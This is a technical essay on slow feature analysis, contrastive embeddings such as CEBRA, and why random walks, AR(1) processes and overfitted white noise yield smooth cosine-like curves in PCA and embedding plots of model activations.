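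Other methods keep the constraints and drop the negatives. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) lists the three loss terms of VICReg, a popular method for images: the squared distance between positives, a penalty on any output whose standard deviation falls below a target (usually 1), and the squared covariances between different outputs. If the positives are samples Δ steps apart, this is very nearly SFA with penalties in place of constraints. *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening* (2018) is even closer to SFA because it builds the whitening into the network, so the architecture enforces the constraints and the loss contains only slowness.

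### Where the match fails

A penalty, unlike a constraint, lets an output shrink to reduce its movement. Suppose a single output is aφ, where φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ at the chosen offset and a is a scale. Its mean squared change is a²(2 − 2λ) and its penalty is (a² − 1)². The sum is smallest at a² = λ, which gives the factor √λ in the spectral embedding. Faster functions have smaller λ, so they shrink more, because the reduction in movement outweighs the larger penalty.

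For the AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9 and Δ = 10, SFA's first two outputs, x and (x² − 1)/√2, both have a spread of 1. The spectral embedding gives them spreads of 0.59 and 0.35, so its parabola is smaller and flatter. At Δ = 1, the embedding's spreads are 0.95 and 0.90, and the two plots look almost alike.

If λ is negative, the best scale is zero, so the function disappears. SFA has no such cut-off and, given enough outputs, also returns fast alternating functions, which it ranks last. Second-order ICA treats slow and alternating functions alike, because its objective amounts to maximising squared autocorrelations. Contrastive predictive coding can also encode an alternating function, because its learned matrix between the two vectors can reverse a sign.

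SFA orders its outputs from slowest to fastest, but the spectral loss leaves the embedding free to rotate, so its axes have no set order. The order can be recovered after training. If f = RΛ^{1/2}φ, where R is the rotation and Λ holds the eigenvalues, then E[ffᵀ] = RΛRᵀ, and the eigenvectors of this matrix give the original axes, sorted by eigenvalue. When two eigenvalues are equal, neither method can determine the corresponding axes uniquely.

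One of the spectral outputs is a constant, which SFA's zero-mean constraint excludes, so three spectral outputs correspond to two from SFA. Seabrook and Wiskott explain that if the encoder can produce a constant, dropping the constraint only adds that constant and leaves SFA's other outputs unchanged.

CEBRA's InfoNCE is further from SFA than the spectral loss is, and how much further depends on the temperature τ. Let s be the score between a reference and a negative. For small scores, the logarithm of the average of e^s is roughly the average of s plus half its variance. If the embedding has mean zero, the average score is zero. Writing f = z/√τ, so that scores are dot products of f, the loss becomes

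$$L \approx \log n + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\right]\right),$$

which is the baseline plus half the spectral loss. At high temperatures, then, InfoNCE also restrains variances and correlations.

The approximation is good at τ = 1 but bad at τ = 0.1. For points spread evenly over a sphere in three dimensions, the exact repulsion term at τ = 1 exceeds log n by 0.161, and the approximation gives 0.167. At τ = 0.1, the exact excess is 7.0, and the approximation gives 16.7. At such low temperatures, the repulsion mostly separates close neighbours, which SFA's constraints do not require.

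The unit sphere changes the constraints. SFA fixes the mean square of each output over the whole sequence but doesn't constrain individual samples. On the sphere, the squares of the outputs must add up to 1 for every sample, so one output can be large only when the others are small. Three outputs leave two free coordinates. Since the sum is fixed, the encoder can't shrink the whole embedding to reduce its movement, as it could under the spectral loss. It can only shift variance from faster functions to slower ones.

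The analogy fits well when CEBRA uses several offsets at once. The spectral version of its attraction term then averages the autocorrelations at the chosen lags. Blaschke and colleagues proposed a version of SFA that maximises a weighted sum of autocorrelations, with weights that decay exponentially as the lag grows. CEBRA weights the lags equally, so long lags have more influence than in that version of SFA.

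### Free responses

The outputs would be slowest if they did not have to depend on the input. Wiskott asked which functions of time, y(t), would solve the SFA problem if the encoder could produce any function, and called these solutions the optimal free responses.

In continuous time, over a sequence of length T, the task is to minimise the average of the squared derivative while holding the mean at 0 and the average square at 1. The calculus of variations turns this into the equation for the shape of a vibrating string,

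$$\ddot{y} = -\omega^2 y,\qquad \dot{y}(0)=\dot{y}(T)=0,$$

where the conditions at the ends follow from leaving y free there. The first condition, at t = 0, rules out sines and leaves cos(ωt). The second requires sin(ωT) = 0, so ω must be a multiple of π/T. With the factor that makes the variance 1, the solutions are

$$y_k(t) = \sqrt{2}\,\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right),\qquad \text{slowness value}\;\left(\frac{\pi k}{T}\right)^2,\qquad k=1,2,3,\ldots$$

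The first free response, y₁, falls once from its maximum to its minimum over the whole sequence, while the second falls and then rises back. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second equals √2(y₁² − 1), so plotting it against y₁ gives a parabola. This curve is derived without using any data. The point moves along it from one end to the other exactly once, in order of time, whereas the AR(1) process produced a parabola along which the point wandered back and forth.

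The autocorrelation of the k-th response over Δ steps is about cos(πkΔ/T). With T = 10,000 tokens and Δ = 10, it is above 0.95 for each of the first 100 responses, while the best function of the AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9 reaches only 0.35. Training therefore strongly favors tracking time if the encoder can do it.

Wiskott developed the theory to explain simulations of a network trained with SFA. Patterns moved one at a time across the network's artificial retina, with blank intervals between them. If an output must stay constant during the blanks, the theory predicts responses shaped like half a sine wave while a pattern is visible, whatever the pattern looks like. The network produced such responses. With many patterns, however, it produced fewer of them than the theory predicts, and predictions about patterns of different sizes failed, which Wiskott attributed to the network's limited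 computational power. A real encoder can therefore come close to the free responses without reaching them, and the timing of the patterns can determine the shape of its outputs.

### Pairs as a graph

Graph-based SFA generalises the method from sequences to any choice of pairs. In *Theoretical Analysis of the Optimal Free Responses of Graph-Based SFA*, Escalante-B. and Wiskott (2015) describe a training graph in which each point is a sample and each weighted edge joins two samples whose outputs should be similar. The slowness value becomes the weighted average of squared output differences across the edges, and the constraints use weighted averages over the samples. Ordinary SFA is the special case in which the graph is a single chain from the first sample to the last.

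If each sample's weight is proportional to the total weight of its edges, the free responses are, after rescaling, the eigenvectors of a single matrix. Each entry of this matrix is an edge's weight divided by the square roots of the weights of the two samples it joins. HaoChen and colleagues derived the same matrix from contrastive learning, using a graph in which an edge's weight is the probability that two images form a positive pair. Choosing positive pairs for a contrastive loss is therefore equivalent to choosing edges for graph-based SFA.

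The choice of which samples to join with edges can determine the slowest free responses. If the edges join all samples of the same class and no others, these responses are step functions, constant within each class. Escalante-B. and Wiskott also solved the reverse problem of building a graph whose slowest free response is a label chosen in advance, and used such a graph to estimate gender from artificial images of faces.

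A time-contrastive encoder at Δ = 1 uses the chain. The two end samples belong to one pair each and all others to two, and with these weights the cosines, sampled at whole steps, are exact solutions. At Δ = 10, edges join sample 1 to 11, 11 to 21 and so on, but nothing joins sample 1 to sample 2, so the graph splits into ten separate chains. A function with a different constant on each chain jumps at every token but never changes over ten steps, so its slowness value is zero, lower than the first cosine's value of about 0.00001.

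If the encoder could produce any function of time, an offset of 10 would not favour a smooth curve. The smoothness must then come from elsewhere, probably the input. Neighbouring activation vectors are similar, and an encoder can't easily map similar vectors to distant points. Adding an offset of 1 to the list also fixes the problem, because it joins the ten separate chains of time steps into one graph.

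### Outputs as functions of the input

SFA proper allows free responses only if the input supports them. In *Understanding Slow Feature Analysis*, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2008) stress that each output must depend only on the current input. Because SFA can't create slowness by smoothing its output over time, it can find a slow output only if the input contains something slow. CEBRA's default encoder meets this requirement, but an encoder with a ten-sample window doesn't, since it can average over the window.

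Under this restriction, Sprekeler and Wiskott showed that the solutions are eigenfunctions of a differential operator that depends on how often each input value occurs and how fast the input is changing at that value. If the encoder can compute any reasonably smooth function, applying a smooth, invertible transformation to the input activations, such as a rotation or a warping, doesn't change the best outputs.

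In *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014) derived the solutions for a variable s that spends equal time everywhere between 0 and L and moves at a speed that doesn't depend on where it is. The solutions are √2·cos(πks/L), which are cosines of the variable, whereas free responses are cosines of time.

Suppose a rat runs back and forth at a steady speed, crossing its track 100 times, and the recorded neurons encode only its position. SFA's first output is then a cosine of position, which goes through half a cycle on each crossing. The first free response goes through half a cycle in the whole session. It is 100 times slower, so its slowness value is 10,000 times lower, but no function of position can produce it, because such a function returns to the same value whenever the rat returns to the same place. If some neuron's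 activity also drifted steadily through the session, the encoder could use the drift to produce the free response, which would then replace the cosine of position as SFA's first output.

The restriction therefore matters only when the input returns to earlier values. A rat's position does this constantly, but an activation trajectory hardly ever does. If a flexible encoder is trained on a single trajectory, requiring its output to be a function of the input would rule out almost nothing, and only the limits of the encoder and its training would keep it from producing the free responses.

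## Why does a random walk come out as a smooth curve?

On average, more than half of a random walk's variance lies along the slowest free response, a cosine that completes half a cycle over the whole recording. Methods that look for large or slow variation therefore tend to find this cosine first. The clearest proof is for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions with the most variance.

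*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that the principal components of a long random walk in many dimensions are cosines of time. The k-th component goes through k half-cycles and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The paper examines a common way to visualize how a neural network learns, which is to apply PCA to the network's weights at successive training steps.

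### The proof

Suppose a random walk takes n independent steps in d dimensions, where d is much larger than n. The steps have mean zero and an average squared length of 1. PCA normally uses the covariances between the d dimensions, but the n × n matrix of dot products between positions has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors show directly how each component varies over time.

The position after s steps is the sum of those steps. In many dimensions, independent steps are nearly perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.01. If each step has length 1, the dot product of the positions at steps s and t is therefore close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. That number doesn't depend on the random directions of the steps, so two unrelated walks of the same length have almost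 the same table of dot products and almost the same PCA plot.

PCA then subtracts the average position. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, showed that the resulting table has a simple inverse. (Strictly it is a pseudo-inverse, because subtracting the average makes one eigenvalue zero.)

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & & & \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & & \\ & \ddots & \ddots & \ddots & \\ & & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ & & & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

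For any function of time y, multiplying out gives

$$y^{\top}My = \sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(y_{t+1}-y_t)^2,$$

which is the quantity that slow feature analysis minimises. The eigenvectors of M are therefore the free responses, cos(πk(t − ½)/n), and their eigenvalues are 2 − 2cos(πk/n). Inverting a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and inverts its eigenvalues, so the variance of the walk along the k-th cosine is

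$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2-2\cos(\pi k/n)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The more slowly a pattern changes, the more of the walk's variance lies along it. The total variance is (n² − 1)/6, and for a long walk the kth pattern's share of it is 6/(π²k²).

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first two together explain 76%, which both papers round up to about 80%, and a three-dimensional plot shows 83%. It takes 12 components to reach 95%.

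Moore and Ahmed's matrix and total variance are correct for a walk with its average removed, although Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say they correct both. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's own total is three times too large because it leaves the average in. They then require the shares of variance to add up to 1, which restores the correct formula.

To test the result, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The first five components generally differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. Each component's share of the variance also matched the prediction, except for the smallest components. A walk in only 1,000 dimensions, with steps larger in some directions than others, produced curves of the same shape with some added noise.

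They then applied PCA to the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, over 1,500 steps in the middle of its training. The curves looked almost the same as those of a random walk, with somewhat more variance along the first component, even though the network was learning to classify images during this time. So a directed process can also produce these curves, and we can't distinguish it from a random walk by the curves alone.

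Moore and Ahmed encountered the problem in research on influenza. Earlier researchers had mapped strains of the H3N2 virus in two dimensions, using tests of how well antibodies against one strain work on another. The map predicted held-out test results, and adding dimensions did not improve the predictions. Moore and Ahmed applied the same procedure to artificial data from a random walk in 100 dimensions and again found no improvement beyond two dimensions. A two-dimensional map can therefore fit well even when the process that produced the data has many more dimensions.

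### When the input has more dimensions than steps

A contrastive encoder is trained to produce slow outputs rather than large ones, and with enough input dimensions it can produce the free responses exactly. Suppose a text has 500 tokens and each activation vector has 4,000 numbers. A linear readout is a weighted sum of those numbers, so specifying its output at every token gives 500 equations with 4,000 unknown weights. Unless some of the vectors are linear combinations of others, the equations have a solution for any 500 target values.

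The readout can therefore produce any function of time, so at Δ = 1 its slowest outputs are the free responses. The cosines are the same whether the vectors come from a random walk, a model's activations or white noise. Seabrook and Wiskott describe the free responses as what the solutions of slow feature analysis typically approach, and with this many dimensions the solutions can reach them.

Such a readout describes one recording, and there is no reason to expect it to work on another. Moore and Ahmed showed this for PCA by computing the components on the first half of a walk and applying them to the second half, where most of the first component's advantage disappeared.

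At larger offsets, the free responses alone don't explain a smooth curve, because a function that jumps between the separate chains of positive pairs can be slower, as measured by the loss, than any cosine. The size of the weights may explain it. For a high-dimensional random walk, the smallest weights that produce the k-th cosine with variance 1 have squared length n/λ_k. With 500 tokens, the first cosine needs weights of length 0.14, while a wave that repeats every ten tokens needs weights of length 13.8, about 100 times as long. Training usually starts from small weights and progresses fastest along directions with large variance, so it probably finds the smooth solution long before the jagged one. *Time-Lagged Independent Component Analysis of Random Walks and Protein Dynamics* (Schultze and Grubmüller, 2021) also found that tICA turns high-dimensional random walks into curves resembling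 cosines, although the result depends strongly on the lag.

### When it has fewer

A text of 10,000 tokens has more steps than a 4,000-dimensional vector has coordinates, so a linear readout can no longer produce every function of time. It can still closely approximate the slow cosines, because they already make up much of each coordinate of a random walk. Each coordinate is a one-dimensional walk, and the average product of its values at steps s and t is proportional to the smaller of s and t, as in the proof above. On average, 61% of its variance therefore lies along the first cosine.

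To isolate that cosine, weight each coordinate by the amount of the cosine it contains, negative if the cosine appears upside down, and add the coordinates up. The contributions from the first cosine all reinforce each other. The faster cosines appear in each coordinate with independent signs and sizes, so they mostly cancel. If the wanted cosine holds a share p of the variance of a typical coordinate, then with d independent coordinates the ratio of unwanted to wanted variance in the sum is about

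$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right).$$

For the first cosine of a random walk, this is 0.64/d, or about 6% with ten coordinates and 0.6% with 100. The formula doesn't include the number of steps, so a longer walk does not make the curve rougher.

Training an encoder for slowness should favor this readout. If a walk has many more steps than dimensions and its steps are equally large in every direction, all readouts with weight vectors of the same length change by about the same amount per step. The slowest readout relative to its variance is therefore the one with the most variance, the first principal component. So at small offsets, slow feature analysis and PCA find nearly the same directions.

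Economists have studied this case closely because they often use PCA to look for a few common causes behind hundreds of series that drift over time. Onatski and Wang showed in *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021) that a few components can account for nearly all the variation in such data even when no common cause exists. Their later paper, *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (2024), extends the proof to series with a weak pull towards their mean. The proof covers any ratio of dimensions to steps, as long as both are large.

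They simulated independent series of 1,000 steps, one for each dimension, and compared the first component with the predicted wave. The correlation was typically 0.78 with 20 series, 0.96 with 100 and 0.997 with 1,000. Changing the number of steps made much less difference. By this standard, an activation vector with thousands of entries has more than enough dimensions, although its entries are correlated and so count as fewer independent dimensions.

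### Parabolas and Lissajous curves

The parabola formed by the first two free responses turns exactly halfway through the recording. This turn comes from the cosines and would be there whatever happened in the middle of the text, but in a plot of activations it could look like a change of direction in the model's processing.

The third free response is also a function of the first. Since cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ,

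$$y_3 = 2y_1^3 - 3y_1,$$

which is an S-shaped curve. Plotting any two free responses against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and at another vertically. The second and fourth form another parabola, which the point follows from one end to the other and back.

Plotting y₂ against y₃ gives a curve that crosses itself. The curve passes through the same point, y₂ = 0.71 and y₃ = 0, one sixth and five sixths of the way through the recording, so the sequence seems to return to an earlier state. Adding y₁ as a third axis separates the two moments, because y₁ is 1.22 at the first and −1.22 at the second. A crossing in a two-dimensional plot is therefore weak evidence that a model has returned to an earlier state.

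PCA, slow feature analysis and the spectral loss produce these curves with different proportions. In slow feature analysis, all outputs have variance 1. In PCA, the k-th cosine has an amplitude proportional to 1/k, so the parabola is half as tall relative to its width as in slow feature analysis. At a small offset, the spectral loss gives the slowest cosines nearly the same proportions as slow feature analysis does, though they may be rotated.

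### What the unit sphere does

CEBRA's usual normalisation to the unit sphere removes the parabola. With only two outputs, the parabola passes below the origin and rises to the left and right of it. Dividing each point by its length moves it onto a circle, so the parabola becomes an arc that covers three quarters of the circle. The samples stay in the same order along the curve, but the sharp turn in the middle disappears.

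An encoder trained on the sphere can reach a lower loss than it would by normalising the free responses, because spreading the points out also reduces the loss. At temperature τ = 0.1, the repulsion term is log n + 7.9 for points spread evenly round one great circle, and log n + 7.0 for points spread evenly over the whole sphere.

A curve can get most of that gain by winding round the sphere. A spiral with five turns from pole to pole is about 20 radians long, and its neighbouring turns are close enough to cover the sphere almost evenly at this temperature. If 10,000 tokens are spaced evenly along it, tokens ten steps apart are 0.02 radians apart, which adds only 0.002 to the attraction term at Δ = 10. An encoder that can produce any function of time would therefore reach a lower loss with a spiral than with a single loop. Real encoders may be too limited to produce one, but the repulsion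 term alone can cause winding in a low-temperature plot, so winding doesn't necessarily mean that the model's activations cycle.

### Recordings longer than the correlation time

An AR(1) process looks like a random walk only over short stretches. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2026) point out in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* that an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.99 behaves much like a random walk, even though economists usually prepare the two differently before applying PCA. The similarity is close if the recording lasts no longer than the correlation time, which is 99.5 steps for ρ = 0.99. In a longer recording, the process has time to return towards its mean, and the slowest cosines account for a smaller share of the variance.

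The variance of an AR(1) process along the k-th cosine is approximately

$$\lambda_k \approx \frac{1}{1+\rho^2-2\rho\cos(\pi k/n)} \approx \frac{1}{(1-\rho)^2+\rho\,\pi^2k^2/n^2}.$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's version of this formula has 2πk/n in place of πk/n. That can't be right for a walk with free ends, because at ρ = 1 the formula should reduce to their own formula for the random walk, but it gives variances four times too small. An exact calculation in Onatski and Wang's *Supplementary Material to "Spurious factors in data with local-to-unit roots"* (2024) confirms πk/n, with a small correction that vanishes for the random walk.

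The slip probably comes from a shortcut in the proof. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein replace the walk's matrix with a circulant one, which describes a walk that ends where it began. A closed walk contains only whole cycles, with a sine and a cosine at each frequency, so its first two components would form a circle. An ordinary walk can end anywhere, and its slowest pattern is half a cycle.

In the last expression for λ_k, the first term of the denominator is the same for every component, and the second grows with k. The first term dominates while k is well below n(1 − ρ)/π, roughly the number of correlation times in the recording divided by π, so the components in this range all have similar variances. For ρ = 0.99 and 10,000 steps, there are about 30 of them, and no single cosine stands out. Chance differences then affect which patterns PCA puts first and how it mixes them.

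The table gives the first component's share of the variance for recordings of different lengths, computed from the eigenvalues in Onatski and Wang for a process that has settled around its mean. The last column describes Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's plots of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions at about the same ratios.

| Recording length ÷ correlation time | Share of first component | PCA plots |
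|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | Almost identical to a random walk's |
| 1 | 52% | First visible differences |
| 10 | 19% | Larger differences |
| 100 | 2% | Random-walk curves unrecognisable |

At a ratio of 10, the second component accounts for 15% of the variance and the third for 11%, so a three-dimensional plot shows less than half of the total.

Real data usually mix fast and slow series, and the slow ones can preserve the effect. In a simulated mixture with ratios spread evenly between 0 and 10, Onatski and Wang found that the first component still explained 38% of the variance. They also describe a test by the economist Harald Uhlig, who compared 245 quarterly economic series with artificial series that were as persistent as the real ones but independent of each other. The leading components of the artificial series explained almost the same share of the variance as those of the real data.

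The individual series don't have to be smooth. Onatski and Wang obtained very similar results from many independent series that each switch occasionally between two values. The optimal embedding of a single two-state series has only two points, but many such series together contain enough slow variation to produce waves.

A flat spectrum is less of an obstacle for a contrastive encoder than for PCA. PCA picks out the slow cosine only if it has more variance than the other patterns, whereas a readout trained for slowness only has to isolate it. At a ratio of 100, the first cosine holds about 2% of each coordinate's variance, so by the formula for the weighted sum, the ratio of unwanted to wanted variance is roughly 49/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates. With 4,000 independent coordinates, this ratio is only about 1%, and the readout is still almost a pure cosine, although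 the PCA plot of the same data has no arc at all. With 50, the unwanted and wanted variances are about equal, and the curve is rough. Whether an encoder can produce a clean arc from such a process therefore depends less on the number of tokens than on how many independent coordinates the activations have for each correlation time in the recording.

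## Does every sequence come out smooth?

Some sequences do not come out smooth, even when they are strongly autocorrelated. For example, an encoder that reads one sample at a time can only turn a one-dimensional random walk into a path that keeps doubling back on itself. A flexible encoder can also produce a smooth arc from white noise, which has no autocorrelation, but only on the training samples. Smoothness can come from the loss, the continuity of the encoder or the width of its input window, and each of these fails in different cases.

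On a smooth curve, consecutive points lie close together and consecutive steps point in nearly the same direction. The path of a random walk in the plane has only the first of these properties.

### The loss on its own

To see what the loss does by itself, suppose the encoder can memorise every sample, like a lookup table with a freely adjustable point for each one. The embedding then depends only on which samples are paired, not on their content.

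According to CEBRA's *Distributions* page, the positive lies exactly Δ samples after the reference, so the pairs split one sequence into Δ separate chains. With Δ = 2, the odd steps form one chain and the even steps form the other. The attraction term acts only within a chain. The repulsion term depends on the positions of all the points, regardless of their order.

A smooth curve and a badly scrambled one can therefore have nearly the same loss. For example, we can reverse the order of the even samples on a smooth curve trained at Δ = 2, so that the second sample gets the last even sample's point, the fourth gets the one before it, and so on. The set of points and the distances within positive pairs stay the same, so the loss doesn't change, apart from tiny effects at the ends of the recording. But the odd samples now run along the curve from left to right while the even samples run from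 right to left, so a line through the samples in order jumps back and forth across the plot.

Under the spectral loss, the smooth curve isn't the best solution when Δ is large. HaoChen and colleagues show that when the graph of positive pairs is disconnected, the leading eigenvectors line up with its separate pieces. At Δ = 10, there are ten independent functions that are constant on each chain, all with the maximum eigenvalue of 1. The embedding has only three outputs, so these functions leave no room for a slow cosine. The best embedding puts each chain on a single point, and the sequence jumps between these points in a cycle that repeats every ten tokens. In a plot of activations, this cycle could be mistaken for a rhythm in the model's processing.

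At low temperatures, InfoNCE on the unit sphere favors stretching each chain into a curve over collapsing it to a point. At τ = 0.1, the repulsion term is log n + 7.7 when the samples are stacked on ten well-separated points, and log n + 7.0 when they are spread evenly. The loss still does not favor aligning the ten curves. If each chain covers the sphere evenly, rotating one of them by any angle leaves the loss unchanged.

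With several offsets, the number of chains is their greatest common divisor, provided the recording is long enough. Offsets of 10 and 20 give ten chains, 10 and 15 give five, and 1, 10 and 100 give one. The loss itself keeps neighbouring steps together only when there is a single chain, as with Δ = 1.

### What the encoder adds

A neural network is a continuous function, so similar inputs give similar outputs unless the function is very steep. Neighbouring samples in an autocorrelated sequence are similar. For a vector AR(1) process with ρ = 0.99 and a total variance of 1, the typical distance between two samples, √(2 − 2r(Δ)), is 0.14 for neighbours, 0.44 for samples ten steps apart and 1.41 for unrelated samples. An encoder that sent neighbours to opposite sides of the unit sphere would have to stretch a distance of 0.14 to 2, a factor of 14. It would also have to bring together samples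 ten steps apart, which are three times as far from each other as neighbours are. Sending unrelated samples to opposite sides takes a factor of only 1.4. Training usually begins with a function that isn't steep, so it will probably find the aligned solution first.

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, measured how much the encoder can matter when the loss doesn't determine the embedding. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s, each labeled by a few of its entries. Each positive pair was two copies of one string, with the entries irrelevant to the label shrunk by random factors. No positive pair joined two different strings, so, as with the chains, the loss didn't fix how the strings were arranged relative to each other.

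Saunshi and colleagues constructed two encoders with the same loss, 4.939. A linear classifier predicted the label perfectly from one encoder's embeddings but with only 50% accuracy, the level of chance, from the other's. A trained linear encoder had a higher loss, 5.134, but allowed 99.5% accuracy. A two-layer network reached a loss of 5.039 but allowed only 74% accuracy, or 90% when training also penalised large weights. These experiments tested labels, not smoothness, but by the same mechanism a simpler encoder can give a more orderly embedding at a higher loss.

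Continuity guarantees only that steps are short. It can't make them line up.

### Random walks in one or two dimensions

A gambler's running total over 10,000 coin tosses takes only about 160 different values. An encoder that reads one sample at a time maps equal totals to the same point, so the recording embeds as about 160 points, each visited about 60 times on average. No choice of weights can make the embedding follow a curve in a single pass.

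The embedding can still look like a smooth curve. The walk moves at the same speed at every value, so the mean squared change of a smooth function f over one step is approximately the average of f′(x)². Minimising this at fixed variance is a Sturm–Liouville problem, a standard type of differential equation. Its first solution rises or falls steadily with x, and its second changes direction once. A scatter plot of one against the other would show an arc, much like the parabola of the AR(1) process, but colouring the points by time would show early and late samples mixed together all along it.

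In two dimensions the points fill an area, and the jaggedness is easy to see. Successive steps of the walk have independent directions, so their average dot product is zero. A smooth encoder is almost linear over a single step, so it can rotate and stretch the steps, but their average dot product stays close to zero, whereas successive steps along a smooth curve are nearly parallel.

The path also crosses itself. In 10,000 steps, a walk on a grid returns to its starting point about 79 times on average in one dimension and about three times in two, and each time the embedding has to return to its starting point too. If the steps are arbitrary real numbers, no value repeats exactly, so a steep enough encoder could in principle separate the visits. In one dimension, it would have to separate values that are on average about 0.016 of a step apart but may occur thousands of steps apart in time.

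A linear readout of a random walk in thousands of dimensions can be smooth, but only within the training recording. If the walk continues, the new steps are independent of the chosen weights, so the same readout gives a jagged one-dimensional walk.

### White noise

In white noise, the mutual information between a sample and the one Δ steps later is zero, so no encoder can get the loss below log n on unlimited data. With unit-length outputs, an encoder reaches log n only by mapping every sample to the same point. Otherwise, samples embedded close to a reference would score higher than those farther away, even though the positive is no more likely than a negative to be close.

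A finite recording always contains accidental patterns, however, and a flexible encoder can exploit them. For a linear encoder, random-matrix theory gives the size of the effect. With T samples of D-dimensional Gaussian noise, the possible outputs form a random D-dimensional subspace of all functions of time. When T and D are large and Δ is much smaller than T, the highest autocorrelation at lag Δ within that subspace is

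$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{c\,(2-c)},\qquad c = D/T \le 1.$$

For a recording the size of the Allen Institute's, with 41 neurons and 127,000 moments, this is a negligible 0.025. For 10,000 tokens with 4,000 activations each, it is 0.80. First reducing the activations to 100 dimensions, without using the order of the samples, would lower it to 0.14. With at least as many dimensions as samples, the encoder can reproduce the free responses exactly. Activation trajectories are therefore far more prone to this problem than the recordings for which neuroscientists developed the method.

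Whether the overfitted output for white noise looks smooth depends on Δ. Training at Δ = 10 links samples 1, 11, 21 and so on into a chain, and splits the recording into ten such chains. Because white noise has the same statistics in any order, this is equivalent to training at Δ = 1 on ten shorter recordings. The encoder can place each chain along a smooth curve, but the ten curves aren't aligned with each other. Samples 1, 2 and 3 are in different chains and aren't similar, so the encoder's continuity doesn't keep their embeddings close, and a line through them zigzags between curves. The output is smooth at Δ = 1, or when training includes offsets that join the chains, but not at Δ = 10 alone.

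On new samples, the curve disappears. A single-sample encoder computes each output from one sample, and the new samples are independent of each other, so the outputs are also independent and form a scatter of points. At τ = 0.1, an encoder that has memorised a spiral with five turns around the sphere has a loss 3.0 below the baseline on the training data, but if it spreads new samples evenly over the sphere, its loss on them is 7.0 above the baseline.

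The nearest published tests on real recordings use CEBRA's label-guided mode. Schneider and colleagues shuffled the rats' positions and directions, which broke their link with the neurons' activity. Training ended at a much higher loss, and the median error in decoding a rat's position on the 1.6-metre track rose from 5.8 to 44.7 centimetres. The embedding covered the whole sphere instead of forming a loop. In theory it should have shrunk to a point, so the encoder had probably fitted some of the accidental pairings or had not finished training. According to CEBRA's usage guide, a uniform cloud is a sign of too few training steps.

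*How to test for*, a public report to the CEBRA developers by the user jgraving, describes the opposite result. The user shuffled the neural data from CEBRA's rat and monkey examples and left the labels intact. The embeddings were still highly consistent with those of the real data, the loss stayed low, and the labels could still be decoded accurately. In later edits, jgraving limited the problem to small datasets, large models and long training, and wrote that a validation split can detect it. The two results are compatible because the outcome depends on how much the encoder can memorise. A single text with thousands of activations per token is close to the conditions in which jgraving saw the problem.

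Contrastive encoders also overfit data that contain real structure. Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?*, trained an image encoder for 5,000 passes through photographs of aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks. After about 500 passes, the loss on held-out images began to rise. The increase came from the attraction term, because the encoder kept pushing held-out images apart, eventually including the two members of a positive pair. The held-out attraction term began to rise before the total loss, so it gives an earlier warning of overfitting.

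Two other common checks are less useful on the training data. The first is agreement between repeated runs. Encoders that memorise a recording at Δ = 1 all approach the same free responses, so they can agree closely even on pure noise. iTuna, a software package for measuring this agreement, uses a score above 0.9 as a general sign of reliable embeddings. Its example for CEBRA-Time trains on the first four fifths of the recording and sensibly computes the score on the last fifth as well.

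The second check is to measure how smooth the embedding is. Wang, Tsin and Engel (2023), in *Predictive variational autoencoder for learning robust representations of time-series data*, studied networks that compress data and then reconstruct them. In one test on independent samples from three clusters, the held-out loss kept falling while the embedding broke up into meaningless streaks. They proposed choosing the model whose embedding moves least from one step to the next, relative to the embedding's size, and this selected more accurate embeddings on their data. Training a time-contrastive encoder at Δ = 1 minimises almost the same quantity, so a low value on the training data is not evidence of structure.

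### Overlapping input windows

An encoder that reads several samples at once can produce smooth stretches from white noise without overfitting. Averaging over a ten-sample window gives an autocorrelation of 0.9 at Δ = 1, and a trained encoder can exceed that.

If the encoder weights the w samples in its window by a₁ to a_w, the output's autocorrelation at lag Δ is the sum of the products a_j a_{j+Δ} divided by the sum of the squares a_j². The window splits into chains just as the recording does, and the longest chain has m = ⌈w/Δ⌉ members, where the brackets mean rounding up. The maximum is the largest eigenvalue of a chain of that length:

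$$r_{\max} = \cos\left(\frac{\pi}{m+1}\right).$$

On white noise, a nonlinear encoder can't produce a higher autocorrelation than the best linear one. With a window of ten samples and Δ = 1, the maximum is 0.96, and the best weights have the shape of half a sine wave. At Δ = 9, two windows share only one sample. Averaging each window then gives an autocorrelation of 0.1, but adding its first and last samples and ignoring the rest gives 0.5. At Δ = 10 the maximum drops to zero. An encoder can therefore still produce substantial autocorrelation when the offset is slightly smaller than the window. With a 40-sample window and Δ = 10, it can reach 0.81.

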